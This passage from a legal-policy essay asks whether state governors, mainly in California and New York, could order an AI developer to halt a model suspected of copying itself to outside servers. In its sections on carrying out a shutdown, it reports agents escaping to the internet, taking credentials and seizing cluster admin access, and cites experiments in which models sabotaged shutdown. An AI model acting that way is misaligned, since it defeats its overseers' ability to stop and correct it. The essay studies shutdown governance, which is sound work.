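The technical judgment is harder to defend. The color tiers that set each county's COVID-19 restrictions depended on infection counts, which public agencies collected and updated and outsiders could check. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model has copied itself to a server its developer does not control. The governor would be relying on advisers who had seen little of the evidence, while the company opposing the order would have seen all of it. Section 8627 covers orders that the governor "deems necessary", which gives judges a reason to defer, but they may defer less when the order rests on a guess about software instead of data such as hospital admissions.

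The largest difference is geography. The risk of catching COVID-19 on the Fresno golf course was limited to people who were in Fresno, but if the San Francisco company stopped serving its model worldwide, most of the people who lost access would live outside California. Neither court had to consider what "within the area designated" means for such a business.

### How far section 8627 reaches

Even before *Gallagher*, some lawyers thought the Act gave governors much less power than Newsom claimed. National Law Review's *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?* distinguishes suspending a law from creating one and argues that emergency orders may only carry out what the Act provides. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act*, by attorneys Stephen Duvernay and Brandon Stracener, reads the Act far more broadly, concluding that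 a governor may use the state's sovereign authority as fully as individual rights permit.

The broad reading has prevailed on whether a governor can make law in an emergency. The easiest way to apply it is to ask whether the legislature could enact the order as a statute. If the legislature could require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model for two weeks, a governor can require it in an emergency, within the Act's limits. Under this reading, SB 53's lack of a shutdown requirement doesn't prevent such an order, because a governor who may temporarily amend statutes may also add to them.

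What survives of the narrow reading is a set of arguments about those limits, and the company would make them even while accepting *Gallagher*.

A company challenging a shutdown order could first argue that the Act is mostly about coordination and relief, such as emergency plans, mutual aid and the use of state workers, but this reading seems too narrow. In support, the company could cite *Government Code section 8628*, which lets a governor direct agencies to prevent or repair damage using the state's own people and equipment. It could also cite *Gallagher*, where the court found the standard for section 8627 in a coordinated response, and argue that switching off a private product coordinates nothing. However, the Act's opening section also declares a purpose of protecting health, safety, lives and property, and the court in *Ghost Golf* quoted that language. Closing a golf course did not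 coordinate anything either, except loosely as part of a larger plan. Still, the company's argument is a reason for a governor to issue a shutdown order as one part of a wider response, with outside experts, instructions to hospitals that rely on the model, and a plan for finding copies.

The company would also argue that if section 8627 already gave the governor every power, the legislature would not have needed to add specific powers to suspend laws and commandeer property. Hiltachk and colleagues argued that the court's interpretation would make other parts of the Act redundant. Section 8627.5, a later addition, supports this argument because it gives governors a special power over rules on delivering food, medicine and other necessities, which would be pointless if section 8627 already covered the subject. No section mentions a power to withdraw a product from the market.

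Section 8565 describes the powers to suspend and commandeer as additional to any others in the Act, so legislators evidently expected some overlap. They have also protected particular products when they wanted to. One section limits when officials may seize guns during an emergency, and the commandeering section protects newspapers. Neither the legislature nor the courts have created a similar exception for software. Governors were also using the Act to give people orders about ordinary things long before the pandemic. Duvernay and Stracener cite a 1983 case in which a court allowed the prosecution of someone who had disobeyed an emergency order to strip a garden of fruit that could harbor fruit flies.

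Bromberg suggests a further limit. Because the Act requires officials to prepare orders in advance "whenever practicable", he regards section 8627 as a last resort for events that nobody foresaw. A company could argue that the state foresaw the problem, because Newsom ordered a study of kill switches in September 2026. But a state can foresee an emergency without having a law ready for it. Epidemics were already on the Act's list of emergencies when COVID-19 arrived, and the courts still upheld the pandemic orders.

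The company's best argument rests on the words "within the area designated," since a governor can designate all of California but not Ohio. No court has decided whether the phrase refers to the act the governor orders or the activity the governor wants to stop. Under the first reading, if an engineer can disable the service from San Francisco, an order to do so operates within California, even though customers in Ohio notice the result. Under the second, the activity must be within California, and a model answering a question in Ohio from a data center in Oregon is not, on any ordinary use of the phrase. The first reading fits the purpose of the Act better when people outside the state control something that threatens people inside it, or the reverse. The second reading fits the separate wartime provision on powers outside the state and the general presumption that California's statutes do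 not govern conduct elsewhere.

### How long the power lasts

The last main provision, *Government Code section 8629*, limits how long a shutdown order can last but cannot authorize one. The governor must end an emergency "at the earliest possible date that conditions warrant". The legislature can end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the governor cannot veto. When the emergency ends, every order under it lapses. If the San Francisco company proved on the fifth day that its fix had worked, the governor would have to end the emergency, which would also end the shutdown order.

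Governors have been slow to end emergencies. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on budgets and policy, counted 295 emergencies between November 2003 and December 2024. The 242 that had ended by then had lasted about three and a half years on average. Governors tend to end them in batches, and Jerry Brown once ended 103 on a single day. Newsom ended several more at once in March 2026 (Newsom 2026, *Terminating States of Emergency*). He had earlier ended a winter storm emergency that was seven years old, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *O Happy Day! Governor Declares End To Winter Storm Emergency*. This record weakens the safeguard on which *Gallagher* relied. It also means that an AI order could stay in effect beyond 14 days, because a governor can reissue it without proclaiming a new emergency as long as the original proclamation stands.

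The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that legislators can end an emergency entirely but cannot cancel individual orders issued under it. Legislators who thought the stay-at-home order had gone on too long could have ended it only by ending the whole COVID-19 emergency, which might have cost the state federal money. A proposed resolution would have done so on the ground that Newsom had changed 200 laws by executive order, but the emergency continued until he ended it in February 2023. In an AI emergency, legislators could not use a resolution to let the company serve its customers again while the state kept searching for copies of a model.

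The office's April 2025 report found other weaknesses. A governor does not have to report regularly to legislators on the use of emergency powers, and can spend nearly unlimited money with little oversight. An emergency does not expire if nobody renews it, although 36 states set renewal deadlines, ranging from 15 days to six months. The office also criticized Newsom for proclaiming an emergency in 2019 to speed up 35 forest projects when there was no active fire and he could have asked for an urgent bill. The same criticism could fairly be made of a governor who proclaimed an emergency because of warning signs from an AI model, though a model that is already opening accounts on outside servers is a more immediate problem than an overgrown forest.

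Several proposals would shorten emergencies. AB 69, a bill from the 2021–2022 session, would have ended each one after 60 days unless the legislature extended it. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Bill proposes term limit on states of emergency* noted that a governor might have proclaimed a new emergency based on the same facts. Bromberg would require the legislature to ratify an emergency after six months. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that a governor should have to renew an emergency after about 30 to 120 days, with a later date for final expiry. Schwab opposes rigid time limits and would instead call legislators into session automatically and let them modify particular orders.

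None of the time limits would affect a single 14-day order, but they would make it harder to keep renewing one. Two other ideas would affect an AI shutdown much sooner. The office recommends barring governors from using emergency powers where ordinary lawmaking would suffice, which would give the company a new argument on the first day. It also describes a Florida law that lets legislators cancel one order while the emergency continues. As of July 2026, California had adopted neither a time limit nor a way for legislators to cancel a single order, and section 8629 still had its original 1970 wording.

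### The three orders under state law

Federal law aside, the in-state access order is probably lawful if the emergency is valid. It applies to service in California and resembles a pandemic closure more than the other two orders do. But a judge might ask why the governor "deems necessary" an order that would do so little about the danger. The order would be easier to defend if the governor had evidence that people in the state were prompting the model to open the outside accounts, or that ordinary use was giving it the opportunity to do so.

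The worldwide service order is a closer question. It is more closely connected to the danger, because a model working for a customer in Frankfurt can attack a hospital in Fresno. Under *Gallagher*, the governor could command the company, whose managers are in San Francisco. But to uphold the order, a court would have to hold that a command carried out in California is "within the area designated" even when most of its effects are not. A judge could reasonably rule either way, or could avoid the issue by upholding the order for customers in California and for service from computers in the state, and blocking the rest.

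Whether the Act allows the development order depends on where the work happens. Section 8627 very probably lets the governor stop engineers in San Francisco from training or using the model, which is much like closing a laboratory. The order should still hold when those engineers use servers in Texas, because the people and their instructions are in California. Its weakest part would be the ban on employees in London or Seattle who run the model on machines outside the state. Nothing in the peacetime part of the Act clearly covers them, so the order would be more likely to hold if the governor directed it at the managers in San Francisco who can tell those employees to stop.

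## New York's weaker powers and the limits other states have added since 2020

If the company in the imagined case had its headquarters in Manhattan, it would have a much easier lawsuit. New York has no equivalent of section 8627, which, according to *Gallagher*, gives California's governor the state's whole police power. A New York governor can declare an emergency, direct state agencies and suspend laws, but none of these powers lets the governor order a private company to stop what it is doing.

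### Declaring, directing and suspending

The New York governor's emergency powers come from three sections of the Executive Law. The state constitution does not explicitly grant any, as Gougeon (2023) explains in *Exploring the Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State*.

New York's governor must first declare an emergency. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 28*, as published by Public.Law, the declaration lasts up to six months, and the governor can extend it for up to six months at a time. The legislature can end it by concurrent resolution.

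The governor can then direct state agencies to help, including by lending equipment and staff to local governments, distributing medicine and food, and doing emergency work on public or private land (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 29*). For example, the governor could send state technicians to a hospital after an AI model broke into its systems. The section contains nothing about giving orders to companies.

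The governor can suspend specific provisions of state laws, local laws and agency rules if complying with them would "prevent, hinder, or delay" the response. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 29-A* (Public.Law) limits each suspension to 30 days, though the governor can extend it for up to 30 days at a time. The order must name the provision, safeguard public health and welfare, and depart from the existing law as little as possible. Unlike California's legislators, New York's can cancel a single suspension order without ending the emergency.

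Governor Kathy Hochul used all three powers in one order in November 2022, before a severe winter storm in western New York. According to Gougeon, she declared an emergency in several counties, activated the state's emergency plan and suspended or modified various laws, including a finance law, so that the state could buy supplies for local governments. The order helped officials act faster, which is the main purpose of these sections.

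### The year of the directive power

For about a year, New York's governor had a power that could have applied to an AI developer. On March 2, 2020, both houses passed the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7919* (2020), which Governor Andrew Cuomo had requested, and he signed it the next day. It let the governor "issue any directive" necessary to cope with a wide range of disasters. Justia's *Suspension of Other Laws* (2020) lists them all, from fires to bridge collapses, and the list includes a "cyber event". If a model had caused a cyber event that year, Cuomo could have ordered its developer to suspend the model for up to 30 days, at least under state law.

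City & State (2020) reported that a few legislators suggested the bill was a power grab. Cuomo imposed curfews and required bars to serve food that same year, so New York's closest precedents for an AI order come from a period when the governor had a power that no longer exists.

The directive power was due to expire on April 30, 2021, but the legislature repealed it early. The repeal was signed on March 7, according to LegiScan's *NY S05357* (2021). The stated aim of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2021) was to "restore the pre-pandemic balance of power". Existing directives could continue for 30 days. After that, the governor could extend a directive only if the health commissioner certified that it dealt with the spread of COVID-19, vaccination or face coverings. The law also allowed legislators to end an emergency declaration.

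The repeal may also have narrowed the definition of a disaster. Before 2020 the definition covered an "imminent" threat. The 2020 law added "impending or urgent", and the 2021 law repealed that amendment along with the directive power. Published copies still contain the added words, and Reinvent Albany's *Empire State of Emergency* (2022) still lists "disease outbreak", another 2020 addition, among the causes of a disaster. A company would argue that only an imminent threat now counts. If a court agreed, a governor would find it harder to declare an emergency over a copied model that might do nothing for months.

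### Why suspending a law does not stop a model

Suppose the Manhattan company's model starts opening outside accounts in February 2027, and the governor declares an emergency. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, gives the company 72 hours to report the incident. The governor could suspend that deadline, but then the company could report later or not at all. Suspending any other duty would also loosen the company's obligations.

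The governor's best reply is that a suspension order may also provide for the "alteration or modification" of the suspended law's requirements and may include "other terms and conditions". The version of California's suspension power considered in *Gallagher* has no such wording. Under New York's wording, the governor might replace the 72-hour deadline with a 12-hour one, because waiting three days for a report would delay the response. A court could well accept that, since the company would have the same duty with less time to perform it.

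The governor might then add a condition requiring a company that reports an incident to take the model offline until the state has reviewed the report. This would probably go too far, because a duty to stop a service is a new duty and is hard to describe as the "minimum deviation" from a duty to send in a form. Gougeon notes that several New York courts have relied on the section's limits to read suspension orders narrowly, although as of 2023 none had used those limits to strike an order down.

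The legislative history also weakens the governor's case. If "other terms and conditions" already allowed commands to private companies, the legislature would hardly have needed to add "any directive" in 2020. The governor could respond that the 2021 repeal expressly preserved emergency powers that existed before the pandemic. Reinvent Albany (2021), a group that campaigns for more accountable state government, complained at the time that those powers were still substantial, but it was objecting to the power to suspend laws. Preserving that power does not authorize the governor to issue commands.

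### What a governor could try instead

A mayor or county executive in New York has a clearer power to command private people than the governor does. Public.Law's *Executive Law Section 24* lets a local chief executive proclaim an emergency on a "reasonable apprehension of immediate danger" and issue orders to protect life and property. Knowingly violating such an order is a misdemeanor. The section lists curfews, closing places of amusement and limiting sales of alcohol or explosives only "as illustration", so other orders are possible.

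New York City's mayor could therefore try to order the company to switch off its model. The company would answer that the section's examples concern streets, buildings and physical goods, and that a worldwide computer service is unlike them. The mayor would have a stronger case for closing the company's office, since the section covers the use of buildings in a designated zone, but that would achieve little if the engineers could log in from home. Local orders also apply only within the city and lapse after five days, so a 14-day order would need two extensions.

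The governor could ask the mayor to act but probably could not order it. Section 28 lets the governor direct how local executives use their emergency powers after a radiological accident, but it does not mention other disasters.

A state agency might be better able than the governor to stop a developer. The New York State Senate's *Summary action*, a section of the Public Health Law, covers any person whose activity, in the health commissioner's opinion, endangers "the health of the people". If waiting up to 15 days for a hearing would be harmful, the commissioner must order the person to stop. According to FindLaw's *Summary action*, the hearing must then take place within 15 days, so a 14-day order could expire before the company had its hearing. The commissioner can use this power without an emergency declaration, and it is designed for use against a particular person or business.

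The section covers only dangers to health. It would cover a model that was helping someone make a pathogen, and probably one that was disabling hospital equipment. It would not cover a model that was opening accounts on outside servers unless the commissioner could show how this threatened patients. The section seems never to have been tested against software, and a judge might suspect that the governor was using a health law to get around the 2021 repeal.

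The most secure route is a new statute, which New York can pass quickly. Its constitution normally requires a bill to be on legislators' desks for three days before a vote, but the governor can waive the wait by certifying facts that make an immediate vote necessary. In *Maybee v State of New York* (2005), Judge Smith wrote for the state's highest court that judges may not review whether those facts are sufficient. The certificate in that case only described the bill, which regulated cigarette sales. The Senate passed the bill the day it was printed, and the Assembly passed it the next day. Chief Judge Kaye objected that the ruling in effect deleted the requirement from the constitution, though she agreed that the law should stand.

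In an AI emergency, legislators could re-enact the 2020 directive power for cyber events only, using wording they have already passed. But they would have to be willing to meet and vote, and the company could lobby them in the meantime.

Without a new statute, a New York governor could probably issue none of the three test orders:

- The in-state access order would fail for lack of authority, even though it is the easiest to defend in California. A mayor might block the model within one city, and the health commissioner might block it across the state if it threatened people's health.
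- The worldwide service order has even less support, because neither local emergency powers nor the health law clearly extends to customers in Ohio or Frankfurt.
- The development order would also fail as an order from the governor. But a mayor or the health commissioner would have a somewhat better argument for stopping engineers in a Manhattan office, since their work is an activity at a known place in the state.

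A statute could authorize all three, subject to the federal objections.

### Courts and legislatures in other states

Schwab counts sixteen other states, with about 43 percent of the US population, where governors have also lost powers since 2020. People filed around 1,000 lawsuits against pandemic measures, but by his account only one permanently removed a governor's emergency power. Legislatures imposed most of the other limits.

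Michigan was the exception. In October 2020, its Supreme Court voted 4–3 to strike down a 1945 law that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had used for her pandemic orders. The majority found that the law delegated too much legislative power because it gave the governor something like the whole police power, indefinitely and with too little guidance. Because the ruling voided the statute itself, a Michigan governor would need a different law to issue even a 14-day order against an AI developer. Developers in other states could make the same argument, but they would often lose. The highest courts of Kentucky and Pennsylvania rejected similar challenges in 2020, and California's Court of Appeal did so in *Gallagher*.

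In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that the state's health secretary had exceeded her statutory authority by issuing sweeping restrictions without legislative approval, but it left the governor's own emergency authority intact. The case suggests that an AI order would be vulnerable if it relied on an agency whose powers were meant for something else, which is the main weakness of using New York's health commissioner. However, an order to one company is much less sweeping than restrictions on a whole state, so *Palm* would not settle the matter even in Wisconsin.

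In 2020 the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld Governor Andy Beshear's emergency powers, reasoning that the legislature could not practically take the lead in an emergency. In 2021 legislators overrode his vetoes and limited emergencies to 30 days unless they agreed to an extension. They also gave themselves power to end an emergency at any time and required the attorney general's approval before a governor could suspend a statute. Beshear sued, and a lower court temporarily blocked parts of the new laws, but the supreme court let them take effect.

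A 14-day AI order would fit within the time limits in Montana (21 days), Kentucky (30 days) and Ohio (90 days). Limits on what governors may do matter more than these time limits. According to Schwab, Kentucky also restricted future business closures, and Idaho barred its governor from altering any statute. A developer could challenge even a one-day order under a restriction on business closures, though it would have to show that switching off one product counts as closing a business.

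### Washington and Texas

Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, has one of the more useful statutes for a governor. Section 43.06.220 of the state's code lets the governor prohibit listed activities in the area of a proclaimed emergency, along with any other activity the governor reasonably believes should be prohibited to protect life, health, property or the public peace. An AI order is a prohibition, so it fits this wording far better than New York's suspension power. The in-state access order would have a good basis in Washington. The other two would raise the same question as in California, because the power applies to the area the proclamation describes.

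Texas, which has large AI data centers, is harder to assess. The *Texas Disaster Act of 1975* covers "man-made catastrophes", and *H.B. No. 1656*, a bill to amend it, includes the rule that a governor's emergency orders have the force of law. But as *Gallagher* held of similar words in California, giving orders legal force does not settle what they may contain. An older Congressional Research Service summary, *Texas Emergency Management and Homeland Security Statutory Authorities Summarized*, mentions specific powers to take private property with compensation, control movement into and out of a disaster area, and limit sales of alcohol, firearms and explosives, but none of these obviously applies to an AI service.

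A company would also cite a Texas section titled "Disconnection of State Computer Networks", which appears in LegalFix's *Subchapter B. Powers and Duties of Governor*. The title suggests that legislators considered computer emergencies but addressed only the state's own networks. Schwab, relying on a 2023 survey, adds that Texas now allows only the legislature to restrict business operations. If that is right, a Texas governor probably could not order a developer to stop serving a model, and commandeering its data center would look like a way around the rule.

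### Did legislatures go too far?

Schwab bases his view that legislatures overcorrected on a distinction between "principled constraints", which make a governor answer for decisions, and "structural disablements", which stop the state from responding at all. His principled constraints include automatic legislative sessions and reporting requirements. His structural disablements include short automatic expiry dates, bans on particular emergency measures, and legislative resolutions that cancel a governor's action and that the governor cannot veto.

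Schwab gives the example of a Montana wildfire that is 40 percent contained when the governor's 21 days run out. The legislators have full-time jobs as ranchers and business owners, and they cannot gather enough members to vote for an extension. Schwab also objects that some of the legislatures were gerrymandered, so representatives of a minority of voters took power from a governor elected by the whole state. He accepts that governors sometimes acted hastily in the pandemic or kept emergencies going too long, but thinks the remedy should leave them able to act.

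His argument about speed applies well to AI, because a model can copy itself much faster than a legislature can meet. He also argues that governors are better placed to handle a crisis because they command emergency managers with decades of experience and health departments with current data. This applies less well to an AI incident, where most of the people who understand the model work for the company and a governor may know little more than a legislator does.

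New York is also a poor example of the overcorrection Schwab describes, though he includes it in his count. He objects to legislatures removing powers that had developed over generations, but New York's directive power was a year old and had less than two months left when the legislature repealed it. The lasting change let legislators end a declared emergency, which does little to prevent a governor from acting in the first days.

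The case for tighter checks rests on how governors use emergency powers when nobody makes them stop. Reinvent Albany points out that New York's governor can renew both emergencies and suspensions without limit. By March 2021, Cuomo had renewed one order about New York City's transit agency 46 times, suspending competitive bidding rules and safeguards against corruption. An AI order could become routine in the same way if each renewal seemed safer than letting a suspect model back online. This risk is a good reason to require a legislative vote on renewals, but a weaker reason to deny a governor the first 14 days, when the facts are least clear and a mistaken order would interrupt the company's service for two weeks.

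### If legislators have to act

Where governors have lost powers, a state may depend on its legislature to authorize a shutdown. Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) examines provisions that 35 states added to their constitutions during the Cold War, following a federal template, to keep government working in a catastrophe. Frazier argues that scholars have focused on governors and neglected these provisions, even though the pandemic left many legislatures with more responsibility and AI may make severe disruption more likely. Legislatures have rarely invoked the provisions, so courts have not decided what events trigger them or how much power they give.

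The template refers to disasters "caused by enemy attack", as quoted in The Fulcrum's *States need to define emergency*. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test would be hard to describe as an enemy. According to Gougeon, New York's version also covers disasters "natural or otherwise", so it could apply to an AI incident with no hostile government behind it.

*State Constitutions in a 9/11 World* (2009) describes how legislatures in many states have used these provisions to pass laws in advance that waive certain requirements, such as a quorum, in an emergency. If an AI system had disabled communications and transport, such a law might let the legislators who could still meet pass a shutdown statute. But the provisions are meant to keep government running, and they would probably not help in the imagined case, where every legislator could still get to the capitol but no majority was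 willing to vote.

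## What an order can reach from a company's headquarters

A governor of California would have authority over the people who run most of the leading AI developers, but not over the buildings where their largest models run. Four of the six companies in the table are headquartered in California and none in New York. The five largest AI data centers are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing through satellite images and permits.

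| Developer | Headquarters | Incorporated in | Sites it uses among the five largest (owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Delaware | Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | Delaware | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon); Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Delaware | None |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) |
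| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Washington | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) |
| SpaceXAI | Texas, through its parent SpaceX | Texas | Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) |

The senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly in San Francisco, while Google's are more spread out. Members of Congress (2026) wrote to an executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in Mountain View, but the laboratory has long had its main base in London.

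Epoch AI's list covers 99 sites worldwide, and the five largest have more than a quarter of their computing power, measured by electricity. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) shows that Stargate, the construction project that supplies OpenAI, has seven US locations, none of them in California. Developers build where they can get electricity, so computing is likely to move further from the coasts. Texas and the Midwest had 33 percent of the country's working capacity in very large data centers at the end of 2025, and TechNewsWorld reports that their share will reach 53 percent within a few years.

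### Jurisdiction over the company

An order to a company headquartered in San Francisco could reach a server in Texas, because it would bind the company that controls the server. To enforce the order, a court would need jurisdiction over that company.

In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation is normally "at home" in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Courts in those states have general jurisdiction, so they can hear any claim against the company, including claims about events elsewhere. The plaintiffs sued Daimler, a German carmaker, in California over its subsidiary's conduct in Argentina, and lost because Daimler was not at home in California. A developer headquartered in San Francisco would be at home there, so it could not use the same defense.

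Courts elsewhere have only specific jurisdiction, which requires a connection between the claim and what the company does in the state. A developer that sells a chatbot to New Yorkers could expect to defend that service in a New York court. The same court would have much less basis for hearing a case about model training that the company carries out in Texas and directs from California. So even if New York's legislature restored the power it repealed in 2021, a governor could use it more easily to control access to a model within the state than to control the model's development.

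Delaware's courts also have general jurisdiction over most of these companies. The state's attorney general spent over a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). But that review concerned a Delaware nonprofit's corporate structure. Delaware's governor could issue an emergency order only if an emergency threatened Delaware, and most of the people who would have to carry out the order work elsewhere.

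Once a court has jurisdiction over a company, it can order the company to act in other places. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a federal court in Texas could stop a San Antonio man from putting the Bulova name on watches he assembled in Mexico City. A judge in San Francisco could likewise order a chief executive to have a model in Indiana switched off. But the court's power does not expand the governor's, so the governor's order must still fit section 8627 of California's Emergency Services Act and respect the constitutional limits on regulating conduct in other states.

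The governor would do best to address the order to the company's officers as well as to the company. OpenAI's officers could hardly claim that nobody at the company had authority to stop a release. OpenAI confirmed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that a safety committee of its nonprofit board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

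### Carrying out a shutdown

Withdrawing a public model is the easiest step. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It restored access in stages, ending with a global relaunch on July 1. An order to stop service worldwide is therefore technically feasible, although any cloud company that resells the model would have to stop too.

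The in-state access order could be harder to carry out precisely. A developer can use internet addresses and billing details to estimate users' locations, which is easier than establishing their nationality. But users can disguise their location, and a business customer in Nevada may relay requests to the model from people in California. If the order required the developer to block every user in the state, the safest way to comply might be to withdraw the model far beyond the state. A governor who wanted a limited order should ask only for reasonable blocking measures.

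Closing customers' accounts does not stop an agent that already has access to other services. An agent acts through ordinary software that holds passwords and digital keys, so engineers can halt it by revoking the keys or cutting its connections, whatever the model outputs. The developer can revoke the keys it issued, but in the imagined case the model has opened accounts on outside servers, and only the owners of those servers can be sure of closing them. An order to the developer would not bind those owners.

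Revoking access can also fail. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal store of software packages, which they were using as a message board. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route to greater privileges and rebuilt the store. By July 8 the agents had regained access to the internet and set up another message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rebuild incidentally cleared the original board, which investigators might have wanted to read. A shutdown order should therefore tell the company to preserve its logs before it wipes or rebuilds anything. Perez examined forty laws, frameworks and other instruments on AI and found that none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

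Stopping agents inside the company is a job for its research and security staff. OpenAI began halting the hacking tests on July 19 and later quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. By then the agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so engineers could not safely assume that humans still controlled every tool for shutting the agents down. Perez argues that shutdown must rely on controls an agent cannot alter, because instructions are unreliable. He cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Most models in those experiments resisted more often when the developer's standing instructions told them to allow shutdown. The experiments used contrived situations. In a test built from realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted about 16 percent of the time.

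Halting training is expensive but possible. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each piece of work before restarting it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the great cost and research delays that resulted. The imagined development order would also last two weeks, so a large developer could evidently survive one.

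OpenAI chose what to pause, and it continued smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards. A development order that banned all internal use of the model would stop such tests too, and the company would struggle to prove that its fix had worked. Since the governor has to end an emergency as soon as conditions allow, the order should permit supervised testing.

If the developer refused to act, the governor might turn to its suppliers. Amazon owns the Indiana site that Anthropic uses, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's machines, but it may not be able to tell which model is running on them, and would then have to stop the customer's other work too. Amazon, Oracle and SpaceXAI are all headquartered outside California, so a California court would need specific jurisdiction over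 them. Washington's governor, who can prohibit dangerous activities in an emergency, would have more direct authority over Amazon, at least for what it does in Washington.

Cutting the electricity would be the crudest method. California's governor has no authority over the power companies that supply data centers in Tennessee and Indiana, and a site may have its own generators. Cutting the power would also stop everyone else's work at the site and could destroy records that investigators needed.

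### OpenAI's procedure for stopping its own models

Members of Congress asked OpenAI in August 2026 how it would prevent another escape. OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). A follow-up letter from Representative Greg Casar dates the reply to August 31 (Casar, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described this work in public.

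For now, people at OpenAI decide whether to pause a model's activity. Automated monitors inspect what the models do and, where available, their written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

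Any governor would need much more than an hour to act. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even a procedure that depends on people could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after using what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring, and a new kind of incident might be harder to detect. Staff can also misjudge an alarm, as they did on June 27 when they allowed the test to continue.

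Casar called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released its logs, said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or explained what happened to the credentials and data that the agents took. A governor would want that explanation before relying on a shutdown, because stopping the agents does not disable stolen passwords.

OpenAI designed the procedure for handling alarms from its own monitors. In the imagined case, the company believes it has fixed the fault, so it might consider the alarm resolved and see no reason to pause. The state's November recommendations would require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models (summarized in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Without such a requirement, the governor's lawyers would have to write an order for systems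 they knew mainly from the company's descriptions.

### Copies outside the company's control

A governor's reach depends more on who controls a copy of a model than on where the copy is. Epoch AI's list includes two data centers in Malaysia. If a San Francisco company rented machines there and could log in to them, its engineers could stop a model in Malaysia as easily as one in Texas. If the company had instead licensed the weights to a Malaysian firm that ran them independently, the governor would probably need help from Malaysia's government to stop the model.

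Partners inside the United States raise a similar problem. Microsoft has intellectual property rights over OpenAI's models and owns about 27 percent of the company, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. A partner with its own copy of a model and its own right to use it could keep offering the model after the developer stopped. An injunction usually also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant evade it, but the partner could argue that it was using rights it already had. The governor might then have to seek a separate order against the partner.

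Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. The company could remove the files from its own website, but everyone who had downloaded them could still run the model, change it or pass it on. All three test orders suit models that a company keeps on machines it controls, and would do almost nothing about a published one. To stop a copy that had escaped to an unknown server, investigators would have to find the server, then persuade or compel its owner to act.

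Perez's study of past incidents suggests that a lack of legal authority is often not the main obstacle to stopping an AI system. He had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and found that in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. The usual obstacle was that nobody had clear authority when the harm came from false information or economic effects, and that nobody had the technical means when it involved physical harm or autonomous agents. The proportions are rough because they depend on press reports and machine classification, but they fit what happened at OpenAI, where staff had the legal right to stop the agents.

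### Penalties for refusing

The penalty under California's Emergency Services Act would matter little to a large developer. Under Government Code section 8665, anyone who refuses or willfully neglects to obey a lawful emergency order commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). At that rate, about $129 million a day, the company would take in enough to pay the maximum fine in less than a second. It would take in about $1.8 billion during a 14-day order, though an order against one model would put only part of that at risk.

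Section 8665 also has no clause making each day of disobedience a new offense, though some other California laws do. Water Code section 6425, part of the law on dams, makes each day of a continuing violation a separate crime with a fine of up to $2,000. Under Government Code section 66641, a person who defies certain cease and desist orders about development around San Francisco Bay can owe $6,000 a day. A prosecutor might argue that each day of refusal was a new crime under section 8665 too, but the company would cite these other laws as evidence that legislators include such a clause when they intend daily offenses. Even $6,000 a day would come to only $84,000 over 14 days.

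The jail sentence is a more serious threat because it applies to individuals. An executive may be willing to let the company pay $1,000 but not to risk six months in jail, and engineers may refuse to keep a model running if they could face charges. However, the section applies only to disobeying a "lawful" order, so defendants could argue that the order was invalid. A trial would also come long after the 14 days had ended.

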